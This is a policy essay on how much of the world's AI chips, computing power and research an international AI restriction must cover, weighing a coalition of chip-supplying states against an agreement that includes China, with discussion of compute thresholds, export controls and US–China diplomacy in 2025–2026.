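# How many states and firms an AI restriction must cover: chips, computing power and researchers

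## What it means for an AI restriction to cover enough

Some proposals to limit artificial intelligence (AI) would stop anyone from training systems above a certain size. Others would restrict AI to tools that people direct, or cap how much computing a finished system may use. Any such limit works only if the right parties accept it. A country gains little by forbidding its own companies to build a powerful system if a company elsewhere builds the same thing a year later. How many states and firms must take part depends partly on diplomacy but heavily on how the industry is organized, because a few companies in a few countries make the chips that the most capable systems run on.

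Those systems are neural networks, very large sets of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network does well at its task. Inference is running the finished model. The computing work for both is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. The Nvidia H100, which analysts use as a standard for comparing AI chips, performs about 10^15 FLOPs a second.

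### What a restriction might forbid

The easiest rule to write down is a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which training becomes illegal or needs permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that four name a figure. These four would ban training above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. The lowest limit is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on AI that far exceeds human abilities. The treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly four times the 10^24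 limit. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Aguirre (2025), sets the cap at 10^27, more than any model had used when the essay appeared.

The number of operations at which a restriction applies largely determines who has to take part. A hundred thousand H100s at full speed need about four months to perform 10^27 operations, and few organizations own that many. A hundred H100s could perform 10^24 in the same time, and many universities and mid-sized companies could afford them.

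Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that AI would keep improving under a fixed threshold, because training data and algorithms would still get better. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability has historically fallen to a third each year. At that rate, after three years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would yield what had once taken about 2.7 × 10^25. Their draft therefore also bans research that leads toward superintelligence. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work.

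A rule can also limit how fast a finished system runs. Aguirre proposes a ceiling of 10^20 FLOP per second, the full output of about 100,000 H100 chips. Scher and colleagues prefer to stop training early enough that no such ceiling is needed, because controls on inference require more invasive inspection.

Other rules concern the kind of system that developers build. Tool AI is AI limited to bounded tasks under human direction, without broad autonomous agency. An earlier version of the idea appears in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which describes advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single agent with its own goals. Aguirre sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. A system that lacks one of the three can still be very useful. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is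 superhuman at its task and took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4. But Aguirre concedes that greatly increasing one of these properties tends to increase the others, and that a very capable general system may be easy to turn into an autonomous one. Inspectors also cannot measure autonomy directly. The essay therefore backs its definition with strict liability, licensing and the two computing caps, so even a regime based on tool AI has to measure computing.

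### States, firms and inputs

Coverage is the share of an input to AI development (chips, computing power or researchers) that lies with parties bound by a restriction. A state, firm or group that the restriction does not bind is an outsider. Coverage can differ greatly from the number of states that have signed and the number of firms under an obligation, though it is easily confused with both. As an invented example, suppose the world has one million advanced AI chips.

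| Regime | Bound parties | Chips they hold | Coverage of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small club | 5 states | 900,000 | 90% |
| Broad treaty | 160 states | 60,000 | 6% |
| Rule on companies | 8 firms | 750,000 | 75% |

The broad treaty would leave nearly all the world's AI computing unrestricted, despite having more signatories. The club of five signatories would cover far more. Restricting eight companies would cover almost as much as the club without any treaty, provided that some government can enforce the rule.

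Real cases are more complicated because "hold" has more than one meaning. A chip may be in one country, belong to a company from another and be rented over the internet by a customer in a third. A rule based on territory will count that chip differently from a rule based on ownership. According to the commentary on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, the draft treaty would still let outsiders rent chips in member states, where inspectors would monitor the use. Members could cut off that access if necessary.

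A percentage can also mislead as the industry grows. If a restriction covers 90 percent of a million chips, 100,000 are left outside it. If the world's stock grows tenfold and coverage stays at 90 percent, a million are left outside. Scher and colleagues make this point against plans that would monitor only newly made chips, arguing that the risk depends mainly on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. How many uncovered chips are tolerable depends on what an outsider could train with them.

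An agreement can also cover less in practice than its list of signatories suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that wherever enough capacity exists to break an agreement, that capacity must be under control. They divide this into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from prohibited uses, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding the chips that already exist. A state does not accomplish any of these just by signing. Using public information, analysts can trace only about three quarters of the world's frontier AI chips to an owner.

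A treaty can require both a minimum number of members and a minimum share of the activity it restricts before it takes effect. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, set both conditions. Article 16, in the text published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), required at least eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of those chemicals. An AI agreement could set a similar condition based on shares of chips, though its drafters would first have to agree on a count of chips.

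### Why chips are the usual object of control

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the early case for governing AI through its hardware. They rate computing power above the other inputs to a model (data, algorithms and skilled people) on each of four properties. Large clusters are detectable, since 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. Chips are excludable, because whoever has them can keep others from using them, and capacity taken up by one user is unavailable to another. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Their production is also concentrated in very few firms.

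Algorithms do badly on the first two properties. Once a paper is online, anyone can copy it for free, and no authority can get the copies back. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. Copies of an open-weight model, whose developer has released the trained weights, also can't be retrieved by a later treaty, and anyone with enough hardware can run or modify them. Weights that a company keeps private are safer, but spies or hackers may steal them. Skilled people fall in between. They are few, but talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a government may do to control it.

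Coverage also suits chips because two parties cannot both own the same chip, so shares of the stock add up to 100 percent. Shares of a published model would be meaningless, because a hundred parties can each have a complete copy.

The argument that data centers are detectable holds only above a certain size. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can generally identify a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents (chips with the combined capacity of 10,000 H100s) by its cooling plant, if nobody is trying to hide it. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter container with no distinctive features. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centers. They add that as distributed training improves, many separate sites will be able to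 train a model together. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that better algorithms, faster hardware and dangerous narrow models that need little computing power could all weaken control through chips.

Firms such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design most AI chips. Fabrication plants then build the processors, using lithography machines that print circuit patterns with light. The most advanced of these machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The Taiwanese company TSMC does most of the leading-edge fabrication. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Packaging, which TSMC also dominates, joins the processor and memory into a working unit. The research group Epoch AI estimates that plants make the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships,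 and that packaging happens about eight weeks before. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90 percent of the world's HBM, by value, and of its capacity for the main kind of advanced packaging, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor output. Memory and packaging therefore limited production that year, although public discussion tends to focus on lithography.

A step in this sequence that so few suppliers control that they can deny it to others is a chokepoint.

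### Denial and restraint

States that control a chokepoint can practice denial, which means keeping an input from outsiders. Restraint means the members of a regime limit their own activities. Proposals often combine the two, but a government can easily practice one without the other.

American export controls are a form of denial, meant to keep China from the computing power it would need for next-generation AI and advanced military capabilities, according to the MIT Center for International Studies. Guidance in May 2026 clarified when exports to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China need a license. The controls depend on allies, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, because the supply chain runs through those countries. But they don't limit what American companies may train at home, so their coverage as a cap on training is zero, however many chips those companies own.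 Pax Silica, the supply-chain initiative that the US State Department launched with eleven signatory states in December 2025, doesn't cap training either. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes its purpose as building a coalition of trusted partners that can compete with China. The initiative shows that a small group of states can organize around chip inputs, but it isn't evidence that they would agree to limit their own AI training.

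A tool-AI regime by definition needs restraint from its members, and it probably also needs denial, which means keeping outsiders from doing what the regime bans. In a post on outsiders, MIRI's governance team warns that if members only restrain themselves, researchers can move to a country without limits, a member can secretly place a forbidden project there, and firms under no obligation can undercut those that pay to comply. The team's draft treaty therefore combines a domestic halt with export controls, and forbids members' citizens and companies from assisting banned research anywhere.

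Denying chips to non-members can encourage states to join a agreement restricting AI, if only members may buy chips or own them without provoking a response from other states. But Sastry and colleagues list evasion and "decoupling" among the risks of controlling computing power. A country cut off from foreign chips has a strong reason to build its own supply, and once it has one, the coalition can no longer threaten to withhold chips or offer them as a reward for joining. This matters most for China, which is the main target of current chip denial and whose restraint, on many accounts, any serious limit requires.

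Proposals disagree about who must take part largely because they make different assumptions about how well these two powers would work. One proposal is a coalition of the states that supply advanced chips: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. It would restrain its own members and rely on denying chips to everyone else, including China.

Another option is an agreement that includes China, and perhaps every state. Scher and colleagues write that a halt, to be effective, "must extend to all countries", with the United States and China in the lead. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, likewise concludes that both countries would have to join. Finke models a narrower agreement, in which the NATO states and China sign and weaker developers stay out. MIRI's team also thinks an agreement could survive if some states stayed out,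 but its coalition includes China.

The last answer is to bind a small number of firms. Aguirre argues that once a legal cap exists, checking compliance would need the cooperation of only "a handful of large companies", because chipmakers can build the limits into the hardware. Aguirre still calls for at least the United States and China each to decide against building superintelligence, and then for an international agreement to assure each that its rivals are keeping to the same decision.

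## The case for a coalition of chip-supplying states

The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could restrict AI without a universal treaty if four things are true:

1. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, takes very large numbers of advanced chips.
2. Nobody can make those chips in quantity without machines, memory or fabrication that only these states supply.
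3. The coalition can enforce a refusal to sell, so that no outsider gathers enough chips to break the limit.
4. Most outsiders want chips badly enough to accept the limit in exchange for them.

Refusing to sell chips to non-members would hold back countries that never agree to the restriction. Offering chips to countries that accept it would bring others in, and each new member would leave smugglers one fewer place to buy from. The plan's main attraction for anyone who doubts that China would sign is that China could stay outside and still be unable to build what the members had forbidden.

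The belief that chips matter this much has guided American policy since 2022. Brookings, a Washington think tank, cites the historian Chris Miller, who says that year's export controls came about because the National Security Council concluded that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Many experts then thought that better AI required only more data, larger models and more computing time. Brookings itself argues that if superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen the controls. But that argument is about whether withholding chips is worth the downsides, and someone who accepts it can still think that withholding them works.

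Kimi K3, a chatbot that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a more awkward case. Zimmermann (2026) reported in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* that Moonshot was quickly catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic. If a Chinese company can get that close despite the export controls, denying China chips might keep it below a cap set well above today's systems but fail to enforce a low one, such as MIRI's 10^24 FLOP, which DeepSeek had passed by early 2025.

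The claim that outsiders are short of chips has better support. In June 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith called computing power China's principal chokepoint in AI. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said publicly that limited access to advanced chips is the major constraint on their plans. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one. If the two countries held all the world's AI chips, a rule on the American ones alone would cover 90 percent of the total. China could add to the remaining tenth through its own production.

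A ban on sales is not enough, because a Chinese company can also buy from smugglers or rent chips in a third country. The American Action Forum, another think tank, lists four bills in Congress that would tighten the American controls: the MATCH Act, the Remote Access Security Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to chips that foreigners use over the internet, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are. Congress is still debating these measures, which suggests that the present controls can be evaded. Feith warned that the advantage in computing power will last only if American and allied policy preserves it.

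### What a coalition would offer outsiders

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an exchange modeled on nuclear policy. President Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, when America led in nuclear technology. He used that lead to make commitments to promote the technology's peaceful uses and reduce its dangers. The speech led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and inspects their facilities. Under O'Keefe's proposal, the United States and its democratic allies would regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of safe AI with other countries. They would also work together to stop non-members from undercutting those rules, partly through export controls on chips. The shared benefits and the threat of export controls would both give outsiders a reason to join.

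Other plans offer outsiders less. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a "strategy of control", at one end of the possible policies, that would keep cutting-edge AI from everyone outside a small club of American allies. The club would certainly include the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership: Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The United States may trust these four most, but none of them makes EUV machines, leading-edge processors or high-bandwidth memory. To deny chips to others, the club would also need the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea.

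A coalition could also offer other countries access to AI instead of chips. The think tank CNAS (2025) advised the US government to help partner countries get valuable AI applications, so that they would feel less need for frontier computing power of their own. This would help a restriction, because a country that buys a service never possesses the chips and can't use them for forbidden training later. But the supplier can cut off the service at any time, and a government that worries about this will want its own chips anyway.

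American technology attracts unlikely partners. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January. But joining a partnership to build AI is much easier than accepting a limit on it. Offering technology in exchange for such a limit would probably work best on countries with no frontier developers, since they'd give up little by promising not to build systems they couldn't afford. China would give up a great deal, so the offer is worth much less to it.

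### The AI Diffusion Rule

The closest thing to a test of these ideas was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration rescinded that May. It covered the sale of the most powerful AI chips and the storage of advanced model weights worldwide, and it sorted countries into three groups (Carnegie Endowment 2025). A small set of close allies faced almost no restrictions. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, remained cut off from American chips. Most of the world fell into a middle group, and the rule capped those countries' chip imports.

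The caps on chip purchases by third countries were new. If controls apply only to China, the number of chips that Chinese companies can rent or smuggle from third countries depends on how many those countries buy. A cap limits that number in advance, even if inspectors never catch a smuggler. Caps also let Washington bargain by offering a larger allowance to a government that guards its chips well.

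The countries in the middle group resented being there. Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania voiced concerns, although all three belong to NATO. Nury Turkel, writing for the Hudson Institute, reported that critics such as the Semiconductor Industry Association considered the rule unrealistic and unenforceable, and said that it shut American companies out of key markets. Turkel thought that export controls should constrain adversaries and leave allies alone. Exempting allies would give up the main purpose of the caps, which was to limit what could reach an adversary through a friendly country.

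The Trump administration said it wanted a simpler framework but then made a series of separate decisions. In April 2025 it blocked exports to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for that market, and in July it reversed the decision. An executive order the same month promoted exports of American AI technology. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began judging applications to export certain chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The Internet Governance Project (2026) describes the overall change as a shift from restricting exports to dominating the world market. The most advanced American chips were still supposed to stay out of China, according to Feith, but policy on weaker chips had become less clear.

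The repeal came just before the main requirements took effect on May 15, so nobody learned whether the caps would have worked. The episode does show how easily one administration can undo a system for denying chips that rests on its predecessor's regulations. A coalition that wants other states to give up AI projects in return for chips would need to promise a supply for many years. Such a promise would be hard to believe from a government that changed its chip policy several times in twelve months. A treaty or an act of Congress would be more credible, though it would take longer to get.

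Like the other American export controls, the Diffusion Rule tested denial without restraint.

### How much slowdown a lead can buy

Some supporters of chip controls want to combine them with limits at home. The best-known is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading American AI company. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The steps need not happen strictly in this order. Amodei suggests an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce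 the risk, if researchers used the time well.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed American legislation that would require a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. The government could also block training runs and releases that pose an unacceptable risk. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, in part because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The answer to those who fear that China would catch up, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that the United States has other ways to slow China down and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei therefore backs three of the bills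 on chip exports, the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts.

If the coalition denies chips to its rivals, it can slow its own AI development as much as it slows theirs without losing its lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coalition is six months ahead of China and slows to half speed while China continues at full speed. The coalition loses half a month of its lead every month, and China catches up after a year. In general, a lead of *L* months lasts *L* / (*c* − *r*) months, where *c* is China's speed and *r* the coalition's, each as a fraction of full speed. If denying chips also cuts China to half speed, the lead stays at six months.

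Under a permanent cap, the coalition stops once it reaches the cap, so *r* is zero and any continued progress by China eventually closes the gap. China would reach the cap in six months at full speed, or in five years at a tenth of that speed. After that, only a chip shortage or an agreement would keep China from passing it. Amodei's reasoning therefore supports a delay much better than it supports a lasting limit to tool AI, which he doesn't propose.

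Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, objects that even the delay is too short. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is far shorter than that. The group modeled a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every improvement in a model, starting in January 2027. Its median estimate was that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A modest lead could allow a delay of that length. Lifland expects that a slowdown of many years would require an agreement between the United States and China, and recommends pausing AI research soon and trying very hard to negotiate one. If China refused, Lifland thinks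 the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing, while working to slow China down, which is close to Amodei's plan.

Parrack, writing for the research organization Forethought, thinks the American lead should be measured in computing power rather than months. The United States has nine times as much computing power as China, and on this view that advantage becomes more valuable as AI systems do more of the research, because more chips can run more artificial researchers and experiments. The United States would therefore lose little by slowing down for a while, so long as it kept the chips. Parrack considers several ways this could go wrong, and the most serious for a coalition is that export controls might fail during the slowdown. Another is that China might pool its computing power when American companies can't. If nine American companies split the American computing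 power equally, each would have only as much as a single Chinese project that pooled all of China's.

The essay *America First* questions whether anyone needs to coordinate with China. It argues that only one country can currently produce a frontier model, and points out that the case for global coordination assumes China might otherwise overtake the United States. If China couldn't, the United States could slow down by itself and would need its allies only to help deny China chips. Moonshot's progress makes it risky to assume that China couldn't catch up, though some of that progress may depend on American progress. In a policy paper, Anthropic asks the government to disrupt Chinese efforts to "distill" American models, which means training a new model on the outputs of a better one. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, slower American progress would slow them down too, because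 they'd have less to copy.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these questions, since it competes with the Chinese companies whose access to chips it wants to reduce. Its paper describes two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies have a commanding lead and one in which China is close behind. Which one happens depends largely on whether Washington tightens or relaxes chip controls. Neither scenario requires American companies to slow down, so a government could follow all of the paper's advice without restricting anything at home.

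### Whether the United States would restrain itself

A coalition that only denied chips to others would leave most of the world's AI development untouched, because the United States has most of the computing power. A government that withholds chips to win a race also has little reason to restrain its own AI development once it is ahead.

The Trump administration's statements in the autumn of 2026 were mostly discouraging for a coalition, which would need strict domestic rules and an international agreement. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, President Trump said that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management, but that the United States would not allow anything to "control and stifle" it. *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that he opposed any form of "globalist regulation", while *Trump opposes AI curbs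 at APEC, acknowledges risks* (IANS, 2026), citing White House pool reports, has "robust regulation". The first wording rejects only international rules and leaves room for strict American ones, but the second seems to reject both.

The administration was still willing to deny chips to others. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) notes that the speech came days after the United States moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips and servers. Within about a week, the coalition's most important member had tightened chip restrictions and spoken against restraining AI. Meanwhile, President Xi Jinping was calling for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

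There is some evidence on the other side. Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and says that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for outside evaluators of the kind Anthropic has let in. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of the AI companies signed that accord. A video in Zimmermann's article on Kimi K3 covers an earlier case in which the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and lifted them after the company added safeguards. Washington can evidently use export law to get concessions from an American developer. But those controls governed where the models could go, and a limit on training would need a different power.

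Congress could give the United States the means to restrain its AI companies. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. A bill would still need the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. Amodei wants any such law to let a federal agency stop a training run. That power wouldn't bind companies to a fixed ceiling, and a later president could appoint an agency head who rarely used it.

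American chip designers depend on the other members' factories and machines, so those members could in theory make the United States accept a limit by cutting off American companies. They seem very unlikely to do so, because Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on the United States for their defense, and the Dutch machines contain American components.

American reluctance also weakens the offer to outsiders. A country that gives up frontier AI in exchange for chips will want to know that the coalition's companies are under the same limit, because otherwise it will have agreed to fall behind. Amodei's September essay combined a proposed AI slowdown with a call for Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Two days after the essay appeared, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported the Chinese commerce ministry's objections.

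## The case that China must consent

Chinese companies kept training larger models after the United States restricted their supply of advanced chips in 2022. The shortage constrained them, but it didn't require any of them to stop at a particular model size. People who think an AI restriction needs China's agreement doubt that a coalition can achieve much more than this by controlling chip production alone.

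### What a chip shortage can't do

A country that agrees to limit training is supposed to stay below the limit however many chips it owns, whereas one that is only short of chips will train the largest model it can, and larger ones as it makes, smuggles or rents more chips. A shortage is also less likely to keep a country below a low limit, because fewer chips are needed to exceed it. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,600 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about a week. DeepSeek has already exceeded that limit.

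Agreements can also fail. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), later withdrew, and continued its weapons program despite UN sanctions. Supporters of chip denial can fairly argue that a real delay is better than a promise that a government breaks. This is a good argument against relying on China's signature alone, but a weaker one against an agreement with inspections, such as the one MIRI proposes.

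Denial also has to delay China for as long as the restriction lasts. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and they want a halt that might last decades. If the coalition stopped completely, a six-month lead would last 20 years only if denial slowed China to a fortieth of its normal speed. Under a cap as low as 10^24 FLOP, members could keep running their existing models but couldn't train one as large as DeepSeek had already trained.

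However, China could match the best American models without being able to build something catastrophic. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long the step from the current frontier to superintelligence would take. If it is long, the coalition could wait, watch China and resume development if it had to, though a plan to resume when China catches up amounts to only a pause.

Denial also encourages China to make its own chips, which would reduce both the coalition's bargaining power and its ability to track chips. When TSMC makes a chip, members can record it at the factory and follow it from there. They can't do this with a chip made in China unless China lets them in, so as China replaces foreign chips with its own, the coalition would have to negotiate for control it already has.

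China seems increasingly confident in its own technology. In October 2026 its government proposed banning or restricting the export of methods for designing 2.5- and 3-dimensional AI chips, which pack components side by side or in stacks. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites Chinese analysts who say the country used to rely on imported technology and now exports it as well. But this doesn't show that American controls caused the change. China had subsidized its chip industry for years before 2022 and would probably have continued even if the United States had sold it everything it wanted. The controls may have added a little to China's effort while taking away the machines it needed most. Which effect is larger depends on how fast Chinese factories can improve without those machines.

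One possible compromise is to sell China chips but not the equipment to make them. MIRI's draft has a similar rule for trade among its members. Chip sales would normally be approved, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a chip is useful for a few years and a factory for many more. Selling China foreign chips would take customers away from Chinese chipmakers while the coalition kept control of the equipment. It would also give China more computing power immediately, which makes sense only if somebody can check how China uses it.

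Compliance is very difficult to check from outside a country. Satellites and spies can find a large data center, but they can't easily tell what the chips inside are computing, and the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one. Scher and colleagues propose on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic. Inspectors would also rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. All of this needs the host country's cooperation. Chips that report on their own use could replace some of the visits, but versions that a determined state couldn't defeat may need another two to five years of development. China would also have to agree to put them in the chips it makes itself.

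A coalition that keeps China short of chips could reply that it needs to know only roughly how many chips China has, not what they are computing. That is reasonable for imported chips, but the estimate will get worse as more of China's supply comes from its own factories. Even if China consented, it could block surprise inspections of suspicious sites on its territory, because MIRI's draft requires both the United States and China to approve them. The draft partly makes up for this with permanent monitoring of declared data centers and asylum for whistleblowers. Each government would also keep spying on the other, and American intelligence agencies would know from a veto where to look.

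### Rare earths and retaliation

China has chokepoints of its own. It refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, 17 metals used throughout modern industry. Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed a license for each sale of seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into powerful magnets for electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles.

In October 2025 Beijing greatly expanded its controls, adding five more metals and some processing equipment and battery materials, according to the newsletter Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The new controls also covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, which China had never tried before. The United States has long had a similar rule for semiconductors, the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to goods made in other countries with American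 technology. A manufacturer in Japan or the Netherlands could now have needed permission from both Beijing and Washington.

Presidents Trump and Xi met that same month, and China suspended the October controls for one year as part of a wider deal but kept the April licensing rules. The suspension was due to end on November 10, 2026. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China extended it the day before, by two months to January 10, 2027. Later in November, China did the same for its suspension of a separate ban on sending the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which are widely used in making semiconductors. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, calling the extension a sign of goodwill and flexibility.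 He may well be right, but two-month extensions let Beijing renew the threat much more often than the earlier one-year suspensions did.

A coalition that tried to deny China chips permanently would have to expect this kind of pressure. Its smaller members might be the first to waver, since they would suffer from the shortages but would have had little say in the policy. But using a chokepoint also hurts China, because buyers who lose their supply will pay for mines and refineries elsewhere, just as Chinese companies pay for domestic chips.

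China doesn't always retaliate, either. Shortly before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November 2026, the United States tightened its chip restrictions. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new curbs as a test of the détente. China nevertheless extended the suspension for gallium, germanium and antimony on November 24, five days after the meeting. So far, China's leverage over rare earths has secured a trade truce but hasn't ended American chip controls. That leverage makes denying China chips more harmful to the countries doing it, but a coalition willing to accept that harm could probably keep the controls in place for some time.

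### What China has been willing to discuss

The two governments discussed AI during trade negotiations in September 2026, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where the presidents agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

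The White House called this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general and doesn't refer here to systems far beyond human ability. In the Chinese version, which ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from the State Council, it is the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and its purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. China afterwards called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

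Before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained what Washington wanted from the dialogue. The two sides would share methods for testing models, and he expected them to go on competing (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Bessent said the presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

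An incident channel, shared testing methods and a principle for military decisions are useful, but they fall far short of a limit on training. Xi has publicly called for cooperation on safety, which makes an agreement easier to imagine. But the call requires little of China, and it doesn't show whether Beijing would accept foreign inspectors in its data centers. On the American side, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails at the September summit because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

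China's clearest recent action on AI is a proposal to restrict exports. On October 16 its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the official list of banned and restricted exports. The draft would ban exports of the core technology in large models trained on sensitive national data, and in AI agents that serve defense, core government work or critical information infrastructure. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country.

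The draft would cover companies that install a restricted model abroad, but not foreigners who use one through an API. It also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). So China, like the United States, has chosen to deny AI technology to others without restricting what its own companies train. Anyone abroad could still download the models Chinese companies have published. An agreement that included China would probably have to restrict open-weight releases as well.

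### Whether denial brings China to the table

Some supporters of export controls would accept much of this but draw the opposite conclusion, that denying China chips is how a coalition gets its consent. They think China will agree to limits only if it badly wants something in return, and that what it most wants from the United States is chips. If China already had plenty, they argue, it would have less reason to sign anything, and Washington would have given away its best offer in advance.

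The events of 2026 partly fit this account, since denying China chips at least didn't make it refuse to talk. China opened a dialogue on AI while the controls were in force, and the Shenzhen meeting produced an agreement on military AI within days of new American curbs.

Other explanations fit about as well. The United States had eased some of its chip controls in January, so supporters of looser controls could also claim credit for the talks. The presidents were also bargaining over tariffs and rare earths, and prominent people in technology and politics had been calling for stricter AI regulation for weeks. China also appeared to have a real choice. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes analysts who thought that Trump had gained little from three summits that year and that Xi's international position had improved.

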